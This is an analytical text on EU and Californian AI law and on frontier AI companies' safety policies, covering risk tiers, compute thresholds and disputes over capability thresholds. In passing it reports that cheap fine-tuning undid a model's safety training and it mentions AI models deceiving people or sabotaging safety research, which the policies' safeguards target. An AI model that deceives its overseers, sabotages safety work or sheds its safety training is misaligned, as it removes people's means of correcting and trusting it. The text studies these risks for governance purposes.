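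This exemption is deliberate, so a club that skips the balancing test has not neglected a duty. But the club may share only what is necessary to protect the child, and the principles of fairness, data minimisation and security still apply. The new basis would not justify sending the coach's entire personnel file to every parent.

The same act contains a second list that readers could confuse with the first. It gives direct marketing, sharing data within a group of companies and keeping networks secure as examples of what may be ordinary legitimate interests, all of which still need a balancing test. A marketing manager who has heard that the UK now "recognises" certain interests might assume that marketing is one of them, and so use a limited exemption meant for emergencies to justify advertising.

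## Risk tiers and computing thresholds in AI law

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, picks out each applicant's qualifications and past jobs, and files them in a database that recruiters can search. The company's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on the tool's classification, which the company initially decides itself.

The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk: banned uses, high-risk uses, uses that call for transparency, and everything else. Modest changes to a recruitment tool can move it between them:

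| What the tool does | Where it falls | What its provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges applicants' emotions from their faces or voices | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Must not sell it for this use |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Risk management, data checks, provision for human oversight, registration and more |
| Files the contents of CVs in a searchable database | A listed high-risk use, but exempt under Article 6(3) | A written assessment and registration |
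| Helps applicants improve their own CVs | Outside the listed uses | None of the above |

The transparency duties can apply to a tool in any of the last three rows, so they are not really a separate level. If the tool includes a chatbot that questions applicants, the provider must design it so that applicants know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Under Article 50(6), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties leave the high-risk requirements in place.

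A pyramid in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, labels the lowest risk level "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)". That is slightly wrong even about the AI Act, since Article 4 requires every provider and every organisation using AI to support its staff's understanding of the technology. It is much less accurate about the law as a whole. A product manager who has seen only the pyramid could easily conclude that the CV tool carries no duties.

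### Claiming the exception for narrow tasks

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. Such systems normally have no material influence on the decision.

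The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of exempt systems, including tools that file CVs, schedule interviews, or check a lawyer's membership number against an official register. A tool that sorts material into "useful" and "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task, because it makes a judgement that may shape the decision.

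The Commission also tries to block some obvious ways around the rule. A provider can't make a ranking tool exempt just by requiring a person to approve the ranking. It also can't split the tool into small modules and claim the exception for each, because the Commission would assess them together. If a system's use is on the list, the system is always high-risk when it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law-firm briefing, this takes a substantial proportion of personnel software out of the exception.

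An exempt system can still cause harm. The European Commission says there is no test of risk beyond the four conditions, so a system that meets one may be exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". Suppose the CV tool often fails to recognise foreign degree certificates and leaves the field blank. A recruiter who searches for engineers will not see those applicants, so the tool affects who gets an interview even though it ranks nobody.

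The draft guidelines support arguments on both sides. The provider could argue that a faulty filing tool is still a filing tool. A regulator could reply that the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and that a tool that hides applicants influences the outcome.

The provider would probably not discover the fault by completing its paperwork. Its assessment should describe the tool's purpose and explain why the use is on the high-risk list, which condition applies, and why the tool does not profile people. None of this requires measuring how often the tool makes mistakes or whose CVs it gets wrong.

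A provider can avoid even this paperwork by concluding that its product falls outside the listed uses. The Commission, for example, treats a program that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording as outside them. A provider that denies its tool is for recruitment therefore leaves no record, unlike a more cautious one that admits its tool is on the list and claims the exception. Regulators can still look at the provider's advertising and instructions, which help determine what the tool is for.

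### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers keep documenting the exception but no longer register exempt systems in the EU database. It reasoned that exempt systems pose no significant risk, so making providers register them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden" (reproduced in Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). This assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which a public register helps outsiders check.

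The EDPB and the watchdog for the EU's own institutions objected in January 2026 that providers would become much less accountable and would have "an undesirable incentive" to claim the exception without good grounds. They were concerned about which pathway providers would choose. A provider that understands the rules may still prefer the exception if nobody outside the company will know that it has claimed it.

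Parliament and the Council both restored the duty to register, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the final deal. The law in force since July 2026 keeps registration but shortens the form. In the law's recitals, the European Union calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can also ask to see a provider's written assessment.

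New York City's hiring law suggests why a record of exempt systems matters. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. An employer that decides the law does not cover its software publishes nothing, so the researchers could not tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law. A register like the EU's would have made it possible to tell some of these cases apart, but not those where the software falls outside the listed uses.

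There is no comparable evidence from Europe yet. The amending law postponed the rules for listed uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts to 2 August 2028. Article 6 is also postponed, so providers don't have to document their use of the exception until then. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's researchers report that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026.

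Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply get a further exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one copy before the deadline may keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Legislators intended this protection, but it gives the maker of a ranking tool a reason to launch by November 2027 and then avoid redesigning the tool, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

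### Other duties on an exempt tool

The CV tool handles personal data, so the GDPR applies to it whatever its risk tier. A missing degree may breach the GDPR's principle of accuracy. Article 2(7) of the AI Act explicitly preserves data protection law. The European Commission also reminds companies that other laws may still apply to exempt systems, but it does so in a footnote, which someone compiling a checklist from the main text could miss.

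Discrimination law also applies from the start of recruitment. The Commission cites the 2008 *Feryn* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated by publicly stating that it would not hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had complained. If the degrees that the CV tool loses belong mostly to people from certain ethnic groups, an applicant could claim indirect discrimination. Once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

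But this duty falls mainly on the employer, who may not know how the tool reads certificates. If the tool were high-risk, its provider would have to examine the data used to develop it for possible biases. The exemption removes that duty from the company best placed to find the fault. If the employer then assumes that an exempt tool is safe to use without checking, the exemption becomes an unintended safe harbour.

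The 2026 amendments made voluntary bias checks easier by allowing providers and users of AI systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. The new Article 4a adds that this permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". This disclaimer applies only to the permission itself, so discrimination law can still give an employer good reason to check. But a hurried reader could take it to mean that nobody has to look for bias in an exempt tool.

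For physical safety, recital 166 of the AI Act describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk. The regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe and requires companies to consider a product's ability to learn and change when they assess its safety. A talking toy that gives a child dangerous instructions would be a clear case of an unsafe product.

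The CV tool falls outside this safety net because employers use it, not consumers, and because a lost job is not an injury. It is also uncertain whether the regulation covers standalone software, since it defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software. The regulation does not cover services as such, although it covers products that a business supplies while providing a service. Its coverage of an AI diet coach on a website is therefore less clear than its coverage of a kitchen scale with the same coach built in, even if both give the same bad advice. The safety net is strongest for physical goods, and citing recital 166 as if it covered everything below the high-risk tier would be a mistake.

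### Whether member states may add duties

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the AI Act might prevent member states from regulating systems on which the Act itself places no duties. They were concerned about full harmonisation, under which member states may neither lower nor raise the level of regulation set by EU law. The draft covered AI systems in general but placed duties on only a few. A court might therefore conclude that EU legislators had chosen to leave the rest free of duties throughout the EU, and tell a member state to set its stricter law aside.

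The final Act gives this argument some support. According to recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The Act then authorises particular exceptions, such as Article 2(11), which allows laws that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI. A lawyer could argue that, because the Act makes this exception for workers, states may not add protections for anyone else.

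The main reply is that an EU law displaces national rules only on the matters it harmonises. Laws against negligence or ethnic discrimination apply whether a person or an AI tool screens CVs, so they are not a competing set of AI rules. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission accepts that national law may restrict the use of an AI system but insists that the classification of high-risk systems must be uniform. Member states have also continued to legislate. Italy's 2025 law on AI requires professionals such as lawyers to tell clients which AI systems they use, which the AI Act does not require.

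On the most plausible reading, general national laws are safe, but a national requirement aimed specifically at the sale of lower-tier AI systems could be challenged. The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the boundary between the two. Under Article 2(11), a member state could probably require employers to audit exempt recruitment tools, if job applicants count as workers. Requiring the provider to test the tools before selling them would be harder to justify, because that article covers employers' use of AI.

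When the Act blocks a national duty, it pre-empts that duty rather than crowding it out. The warning still matters, because full harmonisation can prevent a legislator from closing a gap after discovering it.

### Proving a defect without a broken rule

Tiers also affect what happens in court after an injury. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A manufacturer whose defective product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal files must pay compensation, even if it was not careless.

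An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective. Under Article 10 of the EU Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and the patient dies. The AI Act lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use, so it will require such systems to be appropriately accurate. If the family proves that the system broke this requirement, the manufacturer must show that the system was not defective.

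Suppose a fitness app injures someone by recommending an unsuitable exercise. Because the app is not high-risk, the injured person cannot point to a broken high-risk requirement and must show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the General Product Safety Regulation covers the app, they could cite its general duty to sell only safe products, but proving a breach of that duty is almost the same as proving the defect, so it doesn't make the claim easier in the way that a breach of a specific rule would.

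The app's maker can still be held liable. A court can order it to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Both products must meet the same standard of safety, but a company that thinks only about lawsuits has slightly less to fear from the product with no specific rules.

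Postponing the AI Act temporarily weakens the shortcut even for high-risk systems. If the patient dies in June 2027, the liability rules will apply but the accuracy requirement will not yet be in force. The family would have to rely on another mandatory rule, such as one for medical devices, or use the slower routes.

The directive does not help the applicant whose degree went missing, because it does not cover the loss of a job. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

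### Training computation as a trigger

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, partly by how much arithmetic went into training them. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from.

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

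California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its line at 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. Every developer of a model above the line must report critical safety incidents and publish some information when it releases the model. Only developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Four hypothetical developers that offer a general-purpose model in both places would have these duties:

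| Training operations | Annual revenue | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Full SB 53 duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | Systemic-risk duties | Basic SB 53 duties |
| 5 × 10^25 | $50 billion | Systemic-risk duties | None under SB 53 |
| 5 × 10^24 | $50 billion | Documentation and copyright duties, unless designated | None under SB 53 |

The revenue test deliberately exempts small companies from some paperwork, although a developer's low revenue doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Developers in the last two rows, marked "none under SB 53", still have to take reasonable care under American negligence law.

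### How a capable model can stay below the line

A model can be powerful without using much computation in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and strong commercial reasons to be efficient, which could explain the low figure without any intent to avoid European law.

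Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. A fixed threshold would then fail to cover models it was meant to cover.

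Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Its developer uses 10^24 operations to generate practice answers and 2 × 10^24 to train the small model on them. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to generate training data, so the small model's total is 3 × 10^24. The recital does not clearly require the developer to add the computation used to train the large model, and without it the small model stays well below the threshold.

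Some models also use more computation after training, by reasoning at length before they answer, and the thresholds do not count it. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) that developers could often cut training computation about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more on each answer. Such a model is expensive to run for millions of people, but someone planning a single cyberattack might need only a few hundred good answers.

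Lawmakers must also decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a modifier becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10^25 to become a provider. A company that used 5 × 10^23 operations to make the model better at finding security flaws would have used less than 2% of the original amount, so it would not be a provider under the guidelines.

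The rule is meant to spare the many small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and the Commission expected few modifications to use a third of the original model's training compute. But modifications that use little compute can still greatly affect safety. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid much of its safety training.

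The one-third rule can also leave a model above the main threshold with no provider who owes systemic-risk duties. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations is below the 10^25 threshold. If another company modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more, the total rises to 1.15 × 10^25, but the modification used less than a third of the original amount. Under that rule alone, neither company has to assess the modified model for systemic risk. The Commission could still intervene, since it describes the rule as only an indicative criterion.

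### Computation as a first filter

Defenders of these thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), see computation as a useful initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The figure is also cheap to calculate, and the threshold spares small developers from expensive evaluations. On this view, regulators should use tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs.

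Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss future dangers. Heim and Koessler's defence answers this criticism only if another mechanism covers the models that the filter misses. The EU has one on paper, since the Commission can designate smaller models. SB 53 has a slower one. A state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but a model below 10^26 operations stays outside the law until the legislature amends it.

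Developers usually have no duty under the EU AI Act to assess systemic risk for models below its computing threshold. This is a deliberate exemption, or a gap if a model turns out to be dangerous. A missing assessment is therefore not enough to show crowding out. An example of crowding out would be a developer that used to test all its models for dangerous abilities and stopped testing the smaller ones once the law set a threshold.

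No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows a developer keeping a model below a legal threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the threshold had not stopped companies from building them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but attributed this to better returns from the later stages of training.

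Avoidance would be hard to detect from outside. Economists look for it by checking whether cases cluster just below a threshold. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusual number of firms with 49 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They had exact head counts for a very large number of firms. AI researchers have only a few dozen large models to study, and their estimates of training computation can easily be wrong by a factor of two. They could not reliably distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^25, so regulators would need developers' own training records.

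## Thresholds and labels in AI companies' safety policies

The computing thresholds in AI law depend on how much arithmetic went into training a model. The safety policies that AI companies write for themselves depend mostly on what the finished model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and later counted twelve companies with such policies, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They work in roughly four steps:

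1. The company chooses which dangers to track, such as help with biological weapons.
2. It tests new models for the relevant abilities.
3. It compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards that go with it.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models with this ability, Anthropic commits to screening conversations with filters, checking the trusted users it exempts, rewarding outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protecting the model from theft.

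The three best-known policies cover different dangers:

| Company | Version | Dangers with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |

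Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's framework is much older, but OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

The main argument for this design is that it puts effort where the risk is highest. A model that knows little biology does not need costly filters, which also get in the way of students and doctors. Holden Karnofsky adds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if those abilities arrive. A threshold can also give engineers a deadline for preparing safeguards, and Anthropic counts this pressure among the past successes of its policy.

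A reader looking for an exemption from a company's safety policy can find one in several places. The company may have set no threshold for a danger, or a result may fall just below the threshold. A safeguard may apply only when two conditions are both met. A label such as "experimental" may also seem to exempt a model from the whole policy.

### Dangers with no threshold

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "odd, even now" to leave them out of the company's core threats, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough to be included.

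Anthropic discourages readers from treating the omission as an exemption. It writes that its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that other documents deal with other risks. In the earlier formula for inference from silence, this lowers c, the chance that Anthropic would have listed a duty if it existed.

Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it did not see the omission as an exemption. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in a late 2025 review that Anthropic tested its models' cyber abilities even though it had no formal threshold for them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities, though no threshold in its policy required the restriction.

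Anthropic has made no advance commitment on cyberattacks. If a model suddenly solves most of a set of hacking exercises, OpenAI has to decide whether the model has reached the "High" level, and if it has, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards. Anthropic can respond just as strongly, but outsiders have no written threshold to hold it to.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had thresholds for persuasion, but the 2025 version has none. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework now covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet all five criteria and said it would handle the problem through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning.

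Mowshowitz rejects that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He points out that OpenAI's old "Critical" level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, which sounds severe enough. Google seems to have taken a similar view, since it added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

The exemption was deliberate, so OpenAI broke no promise by using it, but it seems to have affected what the company published. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, a public safety report from February 2025, included tests of persuasion. The system card for o3, which came out the day after the new framework, covered only the three remaining dangers. OpenAI may have kept testing persuasion privately, so publishing less doesn't necessarily mean it took less care. The change also came after OpenAI removed an explicit duty, whereas crowding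 out would happen after it added one.

### Results just below the line

A result can fall very close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier pace, or two years' progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, a field that normally improves ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, would improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

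According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by AI, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would mean improving about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. If the estimate were 2% too low, the true factor would be above the threshold of 2.

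People who looked closely disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had.

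On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, that model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress.

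Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must have an outsider review any risk report with significant redactions. Below the threshold, this review is normally optional, but Anthropic gave METR access anyway. By April, seven months before announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic had also launched some of the ambitious security projects in its plan for that threshold. On these two points, at least, being below the threshold did not lead to less care.

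Anthropic had acted similarly under the previous version of its policy. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that version's research threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage instead of relying on that judgement alone.

But going beyond a requirement does not guarantee good work. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim.

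Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in April and July 2026, while its models were approaching it. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if AI tools make that progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That is believable, but the company should expect the timing of the revisions to raise suspicion.

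Reporting only whether a model is above or below a threshold hides how close it is. Factors of 1.2 and 1.97 both count as "below the threshold", but only the second gives staff a good reason to start preparing.

### Two conditions joined by "and"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it without safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the "High" rating also required these safeguards.

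OpenAI replied that those safeguards are needed only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

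The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about a model with high cyber ability but no proven autonomy. The Midas Project thinks the cyber rating alone is enough, while OpenAI thinks proven autonomy is also necessary.

OpenAI's version is reasonable as policy, because a model that can find security flaws but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to carry out a secret plan of its own. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the 2025 text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on that text, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The commentator mentioned no second condition and had no stake in the later dispute. OpenAI also published its clarification only when it needed to rely on it.

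A second condition also makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. Suppose that tests for cyber ability and tests for autonomy each miss 20% of the models that have the ability, and that the two kinds of test fail independently. Of the models with both abilities, 4% would go without safeguards if either positive result were enough to trigger them, 20% if only the cyber result counted, and 36% if both were required. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones, so the chance of missing it may have been considerable.

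OpenAI handled its doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. For autonomy, it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement to conclude that safeguards against misalignment were unnecessary.

A written promise may well have applied in this case. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and, as Fortune notes, prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke this law. OpenAI denied it, and no regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whose interpretation is correct.

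If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI took less care than it had promised, but that would not show it took less care than before. Earlier models had not reached the cyber rating, so the safeguards were not required for them. The dispute is about what an explicit duty means, and it provides no evidence that an explicit duty weakened an unstated one.

### "Not a frontier model" and "experimental"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. The company said it outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

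It is unclear whether OpenAI had promised a safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI, Google and other companies told the White House in 2023 that they would publish safety reports on significant new models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitment probably covered GPT-4.1. If it means the date of each model's release, the commitment did not cover GPT-4.1, because OpenAI already had stronger models.

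The second interpretation makes the promise easier to avoid as the industry advances, because the promise then doesn't cover any model weaker than the best one, however dangerous the whole field has become. It does have a sensible rationale, which is that a weaker model is unlikely to bring a new catastrophic risk if the company has already tested a stronger one of the same kind and found it safe enough.

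A weaker model can still have ordinary faults. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 and needed four to five hours to write instructions that kept it under control. One of the company's researchers expected many businesses to switch from OpenAI's previous model and reuse their old instructions, which would leave them with new weaknesses. He saw less reason than OpenAI did to treat frontier models differently in safety testing.

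In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave a smaller version to everyone else. This brought in many more users, including people with no technical knowledge, but the label stayed the same. OpenAI did publish some safety results for the model on a new web page that month.

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4.1 than was usual for the company, but this does not show that it tested the model less carefully than it would have without a policy about frontier models. A system card would have helped outsiders judge whether it did.

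Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 is a clearer case of a missed promise. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report that Google called the model "experimental" but advertised it as its most capable and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On either interpretation of the White House commitments, Google owed a public report on this model. The commitments make no exception for experimental models that the public can use.

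Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that more safety information was "forthcoming".

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a short public summary of the model's abilities and risks, followed on 16 April. By then Google had changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview". Google said in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google normally publishes technical reports only on models it considers past the experimental stage. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that an AI governance expert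 called the card "meager".

Google's practice makes sense for a prototype that a few hundred people try, because the product may change every week. It makes less sense when the company offers the prototype to the public as its best model, because the risk depends on what the product can do and who can use it, and the label only describes how finished it is.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of also breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments. This accusation is harder to prove because the signatories agreed to be open about how they carry out their safety policies, but the 2024 text sets no deadline and does not mention model cards.

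If Google's account of its testing is true, it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with its usual care, but the public had to wait about three weeks for information. The delay mattered because people using the model in its first weeks could not have known that it had triggered an early warning for cyber ability, which Google disclosed later. The model had not reached the threshold itself.

### Safeguards applied without proof

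Companies sometimes apply safeguards before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated that version as "High" and used the matching safeguards. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 three months earlier, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons.

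A company may have good reason to add filters before it has definitive proof that its model is dangerous. Suppose the filters would cost $5 million in lost business and prevent $200 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2.5% (5 ÷ 200). A company that waited until it was 95% sure would leave its users without filters for far too long.

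These precautions show that companies sometimes do more than their policies require when a model is near a written threshold. But they involve dangers that already had thresholds, tests and planned safeguards, so they provide little evidence of what companies do when there is no threshold. Anthropic's cyber testing is better evidence of that, because its policy set no cyber threshold.

Anthropic's pause in November 2026 also went beyond its written plan for automated research. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its plan for the automated-research threshold lists security projects, detailed logs and more testing, but no pause. (An appendix does require delays in some situations that depend on its competitors.)

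Caution can also serve a company's interests. A high rating advertises how capable a model is, and early safeguards look good to regulators and in court. These motives don't make users less safe, but the company might abandon its caution when safeguards become expensive.

### Comparing promises with conduct

Critics object that companies themselves choose which dangers to consider, design the tests and interpret the results. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares this to students writing the grading standards and grading their own homework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, welcomes its stronger protection against theft but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement and has limited outside accountability.

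Companies can also rewrite their promises. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations that it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

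Competition is some reason for a company not to pause, but it is a weaker reason to delay a safety report, because publishing a system card on time gives rivals very little advantage.

To find out how often companies keep their promises, researchers have to compare the texts with what companies do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the 2023 commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

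Those scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its models well but says nothing about it would score zero for security. The study also covers companies' promises to a government, not their own threshold policies.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve threshold policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure how good the promises are, so a company could score badly while keeping all of its promises.

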